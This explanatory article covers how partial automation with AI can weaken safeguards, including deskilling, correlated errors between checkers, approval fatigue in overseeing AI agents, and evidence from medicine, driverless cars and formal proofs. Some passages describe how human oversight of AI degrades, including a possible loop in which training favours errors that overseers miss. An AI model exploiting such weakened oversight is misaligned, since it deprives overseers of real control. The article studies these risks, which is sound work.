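# Safety risks of partial automation before general AI

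## How handing part of a job to AI can remove a safeguard

In partial automation, AI does some of the cognitive steps of a job and people do, check or take responsibility for the rest. Examples include a programmer who asks a coding model for a function, reads the code and merges it, and a radiologist who reads scans alongside an image classifier. Partial automation is common in late 2026 partly because the best models can do much of the work in many jobs but not quite all of it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the regular tasks of their own research institute, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two leading models scored 65% on average by the standards the institute applies to human work.

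In England's breast screening programme, two people read each mammogram (a breast X-ray) as a safeguard. If neither sees anything abnormal, the woman gets a negative result; if both see something suspicious, the programme recalls her for further tests. The second reader provides redundancy, which means having more than one person or system do or check the same work, so that one can catch what another misses. The second reading takes a skilled person's time on every scan, so people have long wondered whether software could do it instead.

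The CADET II trial tested this with an older kind of software, computer-aided detection. *A method for exploratory repeated-measures analysis applied to a breast-cancer screening study* (2012) reports that the trial covered 31,057 mammograms at three English centres, most of which were read both by a pair of readers and by a single reader using the software. Of 227 cancers detected, the pair recalled 199 and the single reader with software recalled 198, with half the human reading. Still, each arrangement missed nearly 30 of these cancers, and the count excludes any cancer that nobody detected. The trial also provides little evidence about how well the same reader would do after ten years of relying on the software.

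A safeguard weakens when people rely on a check that has become worse than they think, or drop a check without having tracked the errors it caught. This can happen with AI that is neither general nor ill-intentioned, such as mammogram detection software, which does one task and has no plans. A far more capable, well-intentioned system would raise the same problem as long as it sometimes made mistakes.

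### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the standard account of how automation affects the remaining human operator. It mainly describes industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. The irony in the title is that automating a process can worsen the problems with its human operator. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not they suit a person.

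The cases left to people tend to be the hard ones. *MAMMO* (2018), a design for dividing mammograms between a classifier and radiologists, does this deliberately. The classifier handles the simpler cases, more than 60% of them among groups such as younger patients and women with low breast density, and passes the complex ones on. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it leaves them with mostly difficult scans, and Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. In a plant, operators learn what state the process is in through routine control. Manual operators would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

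Automation also deprives operators of practice. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions and the output settles smoothly at its target, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Losing an ability because a machine now does the work is called deskilling. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability at all, because AI did the work on which beginners used to learn. Bainbridge foresaw this problem too. Former manual operators were running the automated plants of the time, using skills that later operators could not be expected to have. The decline matters because the operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more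 skill than usual.

The other job left to people is monitoring, and they are bad at it. An overseer, the person expected to notice and correct an AI system's mistakes, mostly watches a system that is working. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring people to keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control.

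A more basic problem is that the plant's owners installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge its decisions. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The operator can at best judge whether a decision looks acceptable, and a person in that position is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion, or its failure to flag anything, over other available evidence. For example, when screening software marks nothing on an image, the reader may look less carefully. The paper's last irony is that the automated systems that work best, and so least often need a person, may therefore need the most spending on that person's training.

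Bainbridge's paper is famous, but it is not obvious how far its argument applies to a radiology department or a software firm. The "scattered experiments" it relies on do not all point the same way. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Much of the trouble also comes from having only seconds or minutes to act, and Bainbridge grants that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not pressed for time. A radiologist can look at a scan again, so the part about sudden takeovers fits desk work poorly, but the parts about practice and monitoring do not depend on speed. Three decades later, the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024)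 argue that the field's own remedies, such as training, procedures and further automation, can also enlarge the problem they address.

### What gets past two checkers

Bainbridge's argument is about a single overseer. Whether a less effective overseer makes the whole system less safe depends on what other safeguards could stop a defect from causing harm, and we can calculate their effect with basic probability.

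A checker's miss rate is the share of existing errors or defects that the checker fails to notice. Suppose two checkers examine the same work, with miss rates p₁ and p₂. If the second is an independent check, meaning that its misses are no more likely on the cases the other has missed, the share that gets past both is p₁ times p₂. Often the misses overlap more than that. Correlated errors are mistakes that two or more systems make on the same cases more often than chance would produce, and a coefficient r measures the overlap, with 0 for none beyond chance. Then

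share missed by both = p₁·p₂ + r·√( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

This follows from scoring each checker 1 for every defect missed and 0 for every defect caught. The share of defects that both miss is the average of the two scores multiplied together, which equals the product of the separate averages, p₁·p₂, plus the covariance of the scores. The covariance is r times the product of the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) start from the same identity in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, their work on AI systems that audit other AI systems. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) calls the covariance itself error correlation, which is a much smaller number than r for the same overlap.

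For 1,000 defects the formula gives these results:

| Arrangement | p₁ | p₂ | r | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent checkers | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10 |
| Same checkers, overlapping misses | 10% | 10% | 0.3 | 37 |
| Weaker second checker, independent | 10% | 30% | 0 | 30 |
| Weaker second checker, overlapping misses | 10% | 30% | 0.3 | 71 |
| No second checker | 10% | none | none | 100 |
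| One more accurate AI, no second checker | 1% | none | none | 10 |

An employer who tests each checker separately won't detect the overlap, because with r at 0.3 the second checker still misses only 10% of all defects. But of the 100 defects that the first checker misses, the second now misses 37 instead of 10. The two kinds of harm also compound. Starting from 10 escaped defects, the weaker checker alone adds 20 and the overlap alone adds 27, but together they add 61. For the weaker pair, r cannot exceed about 0.51, at which point the second checker catches nothing that the first missed and all 100 defects get through.

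A correlation of 0.3 is plausible for AI systems. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports correlations of 0.27 on one test set and 0.18 on another between the misses of two AI-text detectors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports values from 0.2 to 0.54 between AI systems looking for errors planted in astrophysics papers.

Each of the worries about partial automation affects a term in the formula. Deskilling raises p₂, the miss rate of the person who checks the AI, and never-skilling raises it for that person's successors. Monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same model or models that behave alike, raises r. In the extreme, it leads to common-cause failure, in which several systems fail at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Removing the second worker has the same effect as setting p₂ to 100%. Automation bias raises p₂, and it also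 raises r because an overseer who trusts the machine when it flags nothing will miss the same defects the machine missed.

Two human readers already make some of the same errors, so their r is above 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a software engineering experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which twenty-seven versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than independence predicts. Some inputs are hard for everyone, and a faint tumour is presumably faint to both radiologists. The overlap between an AI reader's errors and a human's should therefore be compared with the overlap between two humans' errors. An AI that errs on different images from the ones people get wrong could lower r.

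The last row of the table supports a serious argument for automating, which is that an accurate enough AI can make up for the loss of a second check. An AI that misses 1% of defects lets 10 through when it works alone, the same number as two people who each miss 10% independently. If the two people's misses are correlated at r = 0.3, the AI alone does better than they do once its miss rate falls below 3.7%. Having a person check the AI's work would still help. Even someone who misses 30% of defects would cut the 10 to 3, provided their misses were independent of the AI's. That person might also notice if the AI's miss rate rose from 1% to 5% after a change in the scanners or an update to the model. Without that check, 50 defects would get through, and the harm they cause might be the first sign of a problem.

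The formula treats the miss rates as fixed, but they probably are not. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed AI-drafted financial briefs, some with one wrong figure planted in them, and could look up the true figures line by line. In 120 reviews, the experimenters truthfully told the model how common errors were. It made about one and a half more lookups for each doubling of the error rate and caught every error in the lines it checked, so the risk lay in the lines it didn't check. A checker like that checks less as the work it receives gets better, so p₂ rises as p₁ falls, which cancels part of the gain. The experiment involved one AI model and no people, but Bainbridge expected much the same of human operators whose automatic controls had run acceptably for a long time. The formula also leaves out false alarms and counts a missed tumour and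 a mislabelled chart as one defect each.

In August 2026, 40.5% of employed Americans used generative AI (models that produce text, code or images) for work, and their time using it made up 5.3% of all work hours, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, puts the share of hours at 15.1% for computer and mathematical occupations in the second quarter of that year.

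Three views of how this affects safety differ mainly over which terms of the formula will change, and by how much. The first is that partial automation weakens safety. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, and argue that overseeing them erodes the abilities that oversight requires. The second, more hopeful view is that partial automation improves safety on balance, because AI lowers the miss rate by more than the loss of skill and independence raises it. The third is that the outcome depends on design and staffing. The same software can preserve or erode an overseer's skills, depending on whether the employer has people practise unaided, write down their own judgement before they see the machine's, or look for errors planted to test them. Mitchell and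 colleagues recommend all three measures, though they are pessimistic about current practice.

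## The view that partial automation weakens safety

Mitchell and colleagues summarize this view as "oversight degrades the overseer". They are responding to the usual safety advice for AI agents, which is to keep a "human in the loop" who approves what the agent does. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. However, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person can tell when to. Mitchell and colleagues agree that agents need an overseer, because agents make serious mistakes and nobody can test every possible sequence of actions in advance. But they argue that current products contribute to a decline in the overseer's ability to oversee.

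### From approval fatigue to lost skill

An agent asked to fix a bug also produces written reasoning, a plan, and a record of the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them and its exchanges with other programs, all faster than anyone can read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If so, a fast agent can create this problem even when experts could understand everything it writes.

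The agent also keeps stopping to ask for permission. Most requests are harmless and the developer wants the job done, so after a while the developer approves them without paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls much the same process "oversight saturation" and warns that it can be under way long before any particular failure gets through.

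*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. But they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is a reasonable shortcut if the tests are good. The interviews show that heavy users take such shortcuts, but they can't show how many bugs got through as a result.

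An overseer who only approves things also loses situation awareness, meaning a grasp of what is happening in the task and what it implies. When code breaks, someone who approved forty changes to it may have to work out from scratch why an odd line is there, which the person who wrote it would usually know.

Lost skill takes longer to recover than lost situation awareness, which an afternoon's reading can restore. Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents gives people fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and doubt an answer. Beginners may never learn to do these things well. Experts also rely too much on AI, especially slightly outside their speciality, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

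The last step is the most speculative. AI companies train many models partly on human feedback, and judge deployed agents by signals such as how often users complete tasks or object. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary reads well. If the company counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which overseers then approve with even less thought. Training would in effect select for the errors that overseers miss, so they would miss a larger share of errors even if their skill had not changed. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, but they cite no measurement of the whole loop in a deployed system. The loop would matter less where companies replace human ratings with AI ratings.

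One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, whereas an agent partway through a plan asks for permission to act. This distinction is fair, but it only shows that adapting will be harder.

### Why an employer would cut the check

The economic argument is that employers often have a reason to pay for less checking, though they could in principle respond by paying for better checking. Suppose one case in a hundred contains a defect and the first checker misses 10% of defects. A second checker can then help in only one case in a thousand. In the other 999, the second check costs as much and changes nothing, so it looks like duplicated labour and an obvious place to save money. If the employer drops it, the consequences become clear only when a defect gets through and someone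 traces the harm back to the missing check, which could take years for a missed tumour.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write, defend and attack software, argues that when a system patches a flaw in seconds, human approval becomes a bottleneck and companies will remove it. The person who approved each action moves to watching a stream of actions, and then to reading a summary afterwards.

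*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a more general version of this argument. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result doesn't fall as fast because it depends on human time. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm can rationally deploy AI unchecked on these tasks, because it keeps the gain while other people bear part of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also expect checkers to become scarcer through never-skilling, in which people never learn a skill because AI does the work. The argument is weakest where checking is cheap, as it is for code with thorough automatic tests.

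A manager might let skills decline while knowing exactly what will happen. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker who uses AI for a share u of the work. The worker's skill S has a ceiling S̄, and it changes over time according to

dS/dt = κS̄(1 − u) − κS

where κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. If u stays constant, skill settles at S̄(1 − u), so someone who uses AI half the time ends up with half their potential skill. In the simplest case, where the tool helps experts and novices equally, output is

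S + αu − γu²

where α measures what the AI contributes by itself, and γ makes each further bit of AI use less valuable, because the easiest tasks go to the AI first.

If S̄, α and γ are 1, κ is 0.3 and the manager's discount rate is 10% a year, the manager's best choice is to use AI for an eighth of the work. Output rises by 11% at first, then declines as skill fades. It drops below its original level after about seven years and eventually settles 1.6% below it. The manager still benefits, because at that discount rate the early gains outweigh the small permanent loss. A more impatient manager would use more AI and cause a larger permanent loss.

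With α above 1.25 and the other settings unchanged, output in the model ends up permanently higher than it was without AI. The pessimistic result also depends on the first equation, which assumes that skill fades at the same rate whether the worker scrutinises the AI's output or accepts it unchecked. The model is about productivity, so it bears on safety only if the skill that fades is also the one a person needs to notice the AI's mistakes.

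More reliable AI can make the loss of practice worse. In the model in *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a fully engaged worker closes the gap to full skill at a rate proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the share of the time that the AI works. The worker needs both useful AI output to learn from and practice at working alone when the AI fails. Learning is therefore fastest when π is 50%, and about 25 times slower when π is 99%.

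The damage may also be hard to undo. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) shares Bainbridge's worry about later overseers who never did the work by hand, and argues that when they fail, people blame human error and automate more. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) applies a similar argument to current AI, attributing today's productivity gains mainly to experts who developed their judgement before AI existed. Lambiotte's *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population in which people copy their more successful peers. After a temporary period of low AI prices, that population can keep relying on AI even when prices rise again, because people have lost the skills they would need to switch back.

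### Why the decline is hard to see

Managers might act sooner if they could see skills declining, but output rises at first in both the harmful and the beneficial deployments that Caosun and Aral describe, so a manager who tracks output can't tell which kind they have. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends this argument to whole organisations. Its hypothetical manager sees only positive figures, because no account records the lost capability.

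*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of an AI tool for planning radiation treatment at a North American hospital system. The 42 participants included oncologists, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans. Planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better. One administrator asked what the problem was if everything looked good. But a dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two, and a senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the tool, it took them longer than it used to.

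This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Most of it is self-reported by staff, and the exercise without the tool was informal. The researchers did not measure a rise in errors, though some participants recalled near misses. Staff also tended to be more careful with complex or rare cases, and one senior oncologist ignored the tool's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy. Samir Passi is an author of this study, of the developer interviews and of the position paper with Mitchell, so the three are not independent sources.

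*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, but they may have differed from those who didn't ask, so the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the decline. Predictions based on their assisted scores also overestimated how well they would do alone, which shows that an assisted score can be a poor guide to what someone can do unaided.

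Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that oversight may fail suddenly. As long as the AI works, it makes up for gaps in the user's understanding and the tests still pass. When something unusual happens, the user has to work out which assumption failed, and they can't do this if their understanding is below some minimum level. Lin and colleagues propose this threshold but don't measure it in any occupation. If it exists, years of steady quality figures would give little assurance that oversight will keep working.

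### Risk scenarios for 2,078 job tasks

Incident databases are unlikely to show a gradual decline that hasn't yet caused visible harm, so La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) generated hypothetical cases for *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write up to five risk scenarios for each. The model produced 8,356 scenarios and labelled each by severity and by whether the agent was assisting a worker or replacing one. Forty-five workers then each rated ten scenarios from their own occupation, and the average plausibility rating was 4.03 out of 5.

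Of the 8,356 scenarios, 1,420 (17.0%) concerned the loss of decision and oversight ability, in which workers stop questioning the agent's output or judging it independently. These are part of a broader category of 1,782 scenarios called capability erosion. The agent was assisting a worker in 97% of the scenarios in this broader category, and 79% were labeled "limited" in severity, with almost none labeled "critical".

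The percentages are shares of classified scenarios, not of observed incidents, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against treating them as estimates of how often the risks occur. The 17% partly reflects what a language model tends to write when prompted about workplace risks, and the model's training data presumably included many warnings about deskilling. The workers' ratings show only that people who do those jobs found the scenarios plausible.

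La Malfa and colleagues interpret the "limited" ratings as a sign that the risk is gradual and easy to miss. The ratings may also understate the risk, because each scenario is rated by itself and the risks can combine. Another 30.6% of the scenarios describe agents making errors, such as misreading data or giving bad advice, and 88% of those are rated high or critical. In about 70% of them, a person is working with the agent. Preventing harm may depend on that person catching the error, so a limited loss of oversight could let a severe error through.

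### The claims this view depends on

The feedback loop through training could turn out not to exist and partial automation could still weaken safety. The following claims matter more:

- Using AI erodes the ability to check work, or stops people acquiring it. Losing the ability to do the work by hand is not enough, since a developer can forget a language's syntax and still recognise a bad design. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports effects on unassisted ability that range from clearly negative to clearly positive. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the field evidence of decline as one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings.
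- Overseers miss more errors in real work as a result, including in cases where they know the stakes are high.
- Employers remove or thin out checks without replacing them with something as good, and don't test what their staff can do unaided. Regular tests of that kind would expose much of the hidden decline.
- The overseer's miss rate rises by a larger factor than the AI's error rate falls. The World Economic Forum article warns that better AI can mean weaker oversight, but weaker oversight of a better system can still be safer overall. If an AI errs in 10% of cases and the overseer misses 20% of its errors, 2% of cases go wrong. If a new version errs in 5% of cases, the overseer would have to miss more than 40% of the errors before the upgrade increased the number that got through. The bar is lower if the remaining errors are more harmful than the ones the upgrade removed.

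## The view that partial automation improves safety on balance

People who hold this view compare partial automation with people as they work today, who get tired, vary in ability and miss things. Compared with an ideal checker, almost any new system looks dangerous. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' safety record.

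In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them, but doctors miss some. Veeva's *Improving Colonoscopy Quality for Colorectal Cancer Screening in the National VA Healthcare System*, a trial listing, cites an estimate that about 7% of colorectal cancers among patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, occurred after a colonoscopy had apparently missed the disease.

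### An extra pair of eyes

In late 2022 the US Veterans Health Administration (VHA) bought over 100 devices that use AI to highlight possible polyps on the doctor's screen. The VHA couldn't afford one for every medical centre, so it allocated them at random, according to the trial registry MedPath. This made a good experiment possible, because any gains could not simply reflect keener hospitals buying the device first.

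*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) analysed over 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 facilities with computer-aided detection devices and 97 without them. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The net gain was 4.9 percentage points, or about one extra patient in twenty. Most earlier studies of everyday practice had not found the benefit seen in controlled trials.

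Dominitz had expected weaker doctors to gain the most, but he told GI & Hepatology News that adenoma detection rates rose by a similar amount for everyone, even doctors who started above 65% (*AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*). Of the doctors who started below the 40% benchmark, 55% reached it with the device, compared with 20% without it. Examinations took no longer, and doctors didn't remove noticeably more harmless tissue. The VHA has since decided to buy the device for all its facilities, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. At that volume, a gain of 4.9 percentage points would mean finding adenomas in nearly 12,000 more patients a year than if no facility had the device.

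The study doesn't show that fewer veterans will get cancer. The researchers had no data on polyp size, so the extra adenomas may be mostly small ones that would never have caused harm. The device also didn't improve detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancerous. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) mentions a large European trial that should show the effect on cancer and deaths.

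The researchers also didn't test how well doctors perform without the device once they are used to it. If skill or attention declined during the study, the measured gain already includes the effect on examinations done with the device. It doesn't show how doctors would perform when the device is broken, or how a doctor who trained with it from the start would manage alone. An editorial published with the study warned that trainees could come to use the device as a crutch, and that their lack of skill might not be noticed until they had to work without it.

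Breast screening offers similar encouragement, since a Swedish randomised trial found more cancers with AI-supported reading.

### AI in place of the person

Some of the most impressive numbers come from systems that do the whole task. Waymo analysed 271.3 million miles driven by its driverless taxis in five US urban areas through June 2026. The taxis were in 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers (0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77, whoever was at fault) and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

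Waymo did this analysis itself and had to estimate the injury rate for human drivers. It started from police-reported crashes on the kinds of road its taxis use, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where the taxis drive most. It then raised the rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

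An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the result. The institute reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The institute relied on Waymo for the mileage data.

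Waymo's record is good evidence that an accurate enough AI doesn't need a human checker in the car, but it isn't evidence that a human driver supervising an AI is safer. IIHS notes that cars in which the driver must stay ready to take over carry different risks, because supervising is monotonous and many drivers trust the system too much.

Crash rates are also weak evidence about rare, large failures. If a disaster happened on average once every 90 million miles, there would still be about a 5% chance of driving 271 million miles without one. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but a software fault can affect many cars at once, and Waymo has had fleet-wide problems.

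Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnoses a simulated patient step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. One language model plays five doctors, including one who ranks the most likely diagnoses, one who chooses tests and one who argues against the diagnosis the others are starting to favour. 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Without this set-up, GPT-5 pursued nerve problems and missed the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet low in fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy.

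Microsoft's researchers published results for MAI-DxO, an AI diagnostic system, in *Science* in October 2026. It found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. The emergency cases probably matter more for everyday safety, since journals tend to publish unusual cases.

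The physicians worked alone, without the specialists who would often take over such cases in a hospital, and the simulation couldn't measure whether patients got better. It also compared AI with doctors rather than comparing doctors with and without AI. If a doctor with the final say overruled a third of MAI-DxO's correct diagnoses and corrected none of its wrong ones, accuracy on the complex cases would fall from 83% to about 55%. Because the same model plays all five doctors, the one who objects may miss the same things as the others. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital to compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones.

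### Skills people can afford to lose

On the hopeful view, much of what people call deskilling is like drivers' reliance on satellite navigation. Many drivers would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city without it, but few people consider this a serious safety problem. If the device fails, the driver usually notices and can stop to ask the way. If this view is right, measuring how much worse people have become at doing a task unaided would exaggerate the danger.

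Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) make this argument about medicine in *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, using the calculator as their precedent. Calculators took over routine arithmetic and let mathematicians concentrate on harder problems. Oettl and colleagues similarly expect AI to let doctors spend more time on complex procedures, patients and validating AI systems. They also cite a study in which radiology residents made fewer errors with an AI tool and stayed alert to its mistakes, though the study doesn't show how the residents would do without the tool.

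The calculator is a favorable comparison for AI, because calculators almost never get a sum wrong and nobody needs to check them. Losing a skill is harmless if people can recover when the tool fails and don't need the skill to judge its output. Map reading mostly meets these conditions, but finding polyps doesn't, because the doctor still has to notice the ones the device fails to highlight, and a missed polyp gives no sign that anything went wrong. Oettl and colleagues themselves say that validating AI will require deep medical knowledge, and they consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat than deskilling.

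Even a skill that still matters can be worth losing if the tool helps enough. Dominitz compares the colonoscopy device to blind-spot indicators in cars, which might make drivers worse without them but prevent accidents while they work. If a device raises a doctor's detection rate from 50% to 55%, but reliance on it lowers the doctor's unaided rate to 45%, patients are worse off on average only if the device is unavailable more than half the time. This assumes that the assisted rate stays at 55% as the doctor's own skill fades, which nobody has established over a whole career.

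### Repairing a flaw once

If a hundred radiologists tend to overlook the same kind of tumour, someone has to discover this and retrain each of them. If they all use one model, a single report of the flaw can lead the developer to send a fix to every hospital. An auditor can also test the model on the same ten thousand images before and after an update, which is much harder to do with people because they get tired and may remember the images. A shared system spreads its flaws to every user, but it also gives all of them a reason to look for those flaws.

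Flaws in driverless cars can be fixed only if someone has the data to find them. US companies must report driverless crashes but not the miles their cars travel, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

A flaw also has to be fixed after it is found. When the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects, the model flagged 23,019 possible security flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that by 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects' code. AI had made the search much faster, but people still had to confirm the flaws and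 get the repairs accepted.

### Checks nobody could afford before

AI can also add checks where there were none. Programmers usually test software by running it on example inputs, which doesn't show how it behaves on other inputs. A formal proof can cover every possible input within stated limits. Until recently, such proofs took years of expert effort, which is why most projects went without them, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

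In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries, code that many other programs use. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes, and turned what each test looks for into a precise mathematical statement about the compiled program. Claude proved each statement, and Rocq, a conventional proof-checking program, verified every step. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. Claude also patched bugs it found.

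Rocq checks the proof without relying on Claude's judgement, so a mistake in Claude's reasoning should make the proof fail. This makes Rocq a nearly independent check, which a second, similar AI model may not be. Nobody needs to read the whole proof, so the volume of AI output is less of a problem than in ordinary code review.

The proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of one type of processor running a single thread. They don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. People also have to check that Claude proved the statement they cared about. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human work went into writing and reviewing such statements, and the company warns that a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of them. Succinct still found auditing the statements significantly easier than checking the original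 argument by hand.

### What has to be true for the hopeful view

Showing that partial automation improves safety requires evidence that people working with AI do better than people did before, in ordinary work as well as in simulations. The Veterans study shows such an improvement in finding adenomas. A high score for an AI working alone isn't enough, because the person who makes the final decision can waste the AI's advantage or add to it.

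The gain has to last after the people who learned the job without AI retire. For that to happen, either trainees must learn the skills they need to check the AI, or the AI must become reliable enough that those skills no longer matter. The studies of colonoscopy and diagnosis did not measure either of these.

Partial automation improves safety on balance only if rare failures don't cancel the everyday gains. Waymo's analysis implies 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, so a fleet-wide fault would have had to cause more than 841 additional injury crashes to outweigh that benefit. This margin is wide, but it counts a bruise and a death equally, and other industries may not have as wide a margin.

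Developers have to find shared flaws and get fixes to users before those flaws do great harm. This is easier if outsiders can see failures and know how much people use the system.

Employers must also not drop an old check because they have added a new one that catches different errors. A proof that a library won't crash clearly improves safety, but the gain is less clear if the company then cancels the review where a programmer would have noticed the code sending customers' data to the wrong address.

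## The view that design and staffing decide the outcome

On the third view, whether AI makes radiology or programming safer depends on how the tool is designed and how people work with it. Suppose two hospitals buy the same mammogram classifier. In one, the software marks suspicious spots before the radiologist looks, and the radiologist reads every scan that way for years. In the other, the radiologist records a verdict before seeing the marks, and reads without the software one day a week. The radiologist at the first hospital probably comes to miss more cancers, and more of the same ones the software misses. The second hospital may avoid both problems, though its readings take somewhat longer.

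Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, argue that the danger is "unstructured delegation" rather than deskilling in itself. In their view, the trouble starts when AI takes over evaluating claims and nobody changes what the people do. This position paper argues for redesigning the work but doesn't test any redesign.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind, take a similar view of AI agents. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, they borrow from management theory the idea that no organisational structure is best everywhere. They argue that how closely a person should supervise an agent depends on how much harm a failure would do, how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Deleting a database, for instance, needs closer supervision than flagging an entry in it. They also want to know how many agents one person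 can oversee without tiring or missing too much, which presumably differs between fields.

### Levels of automation

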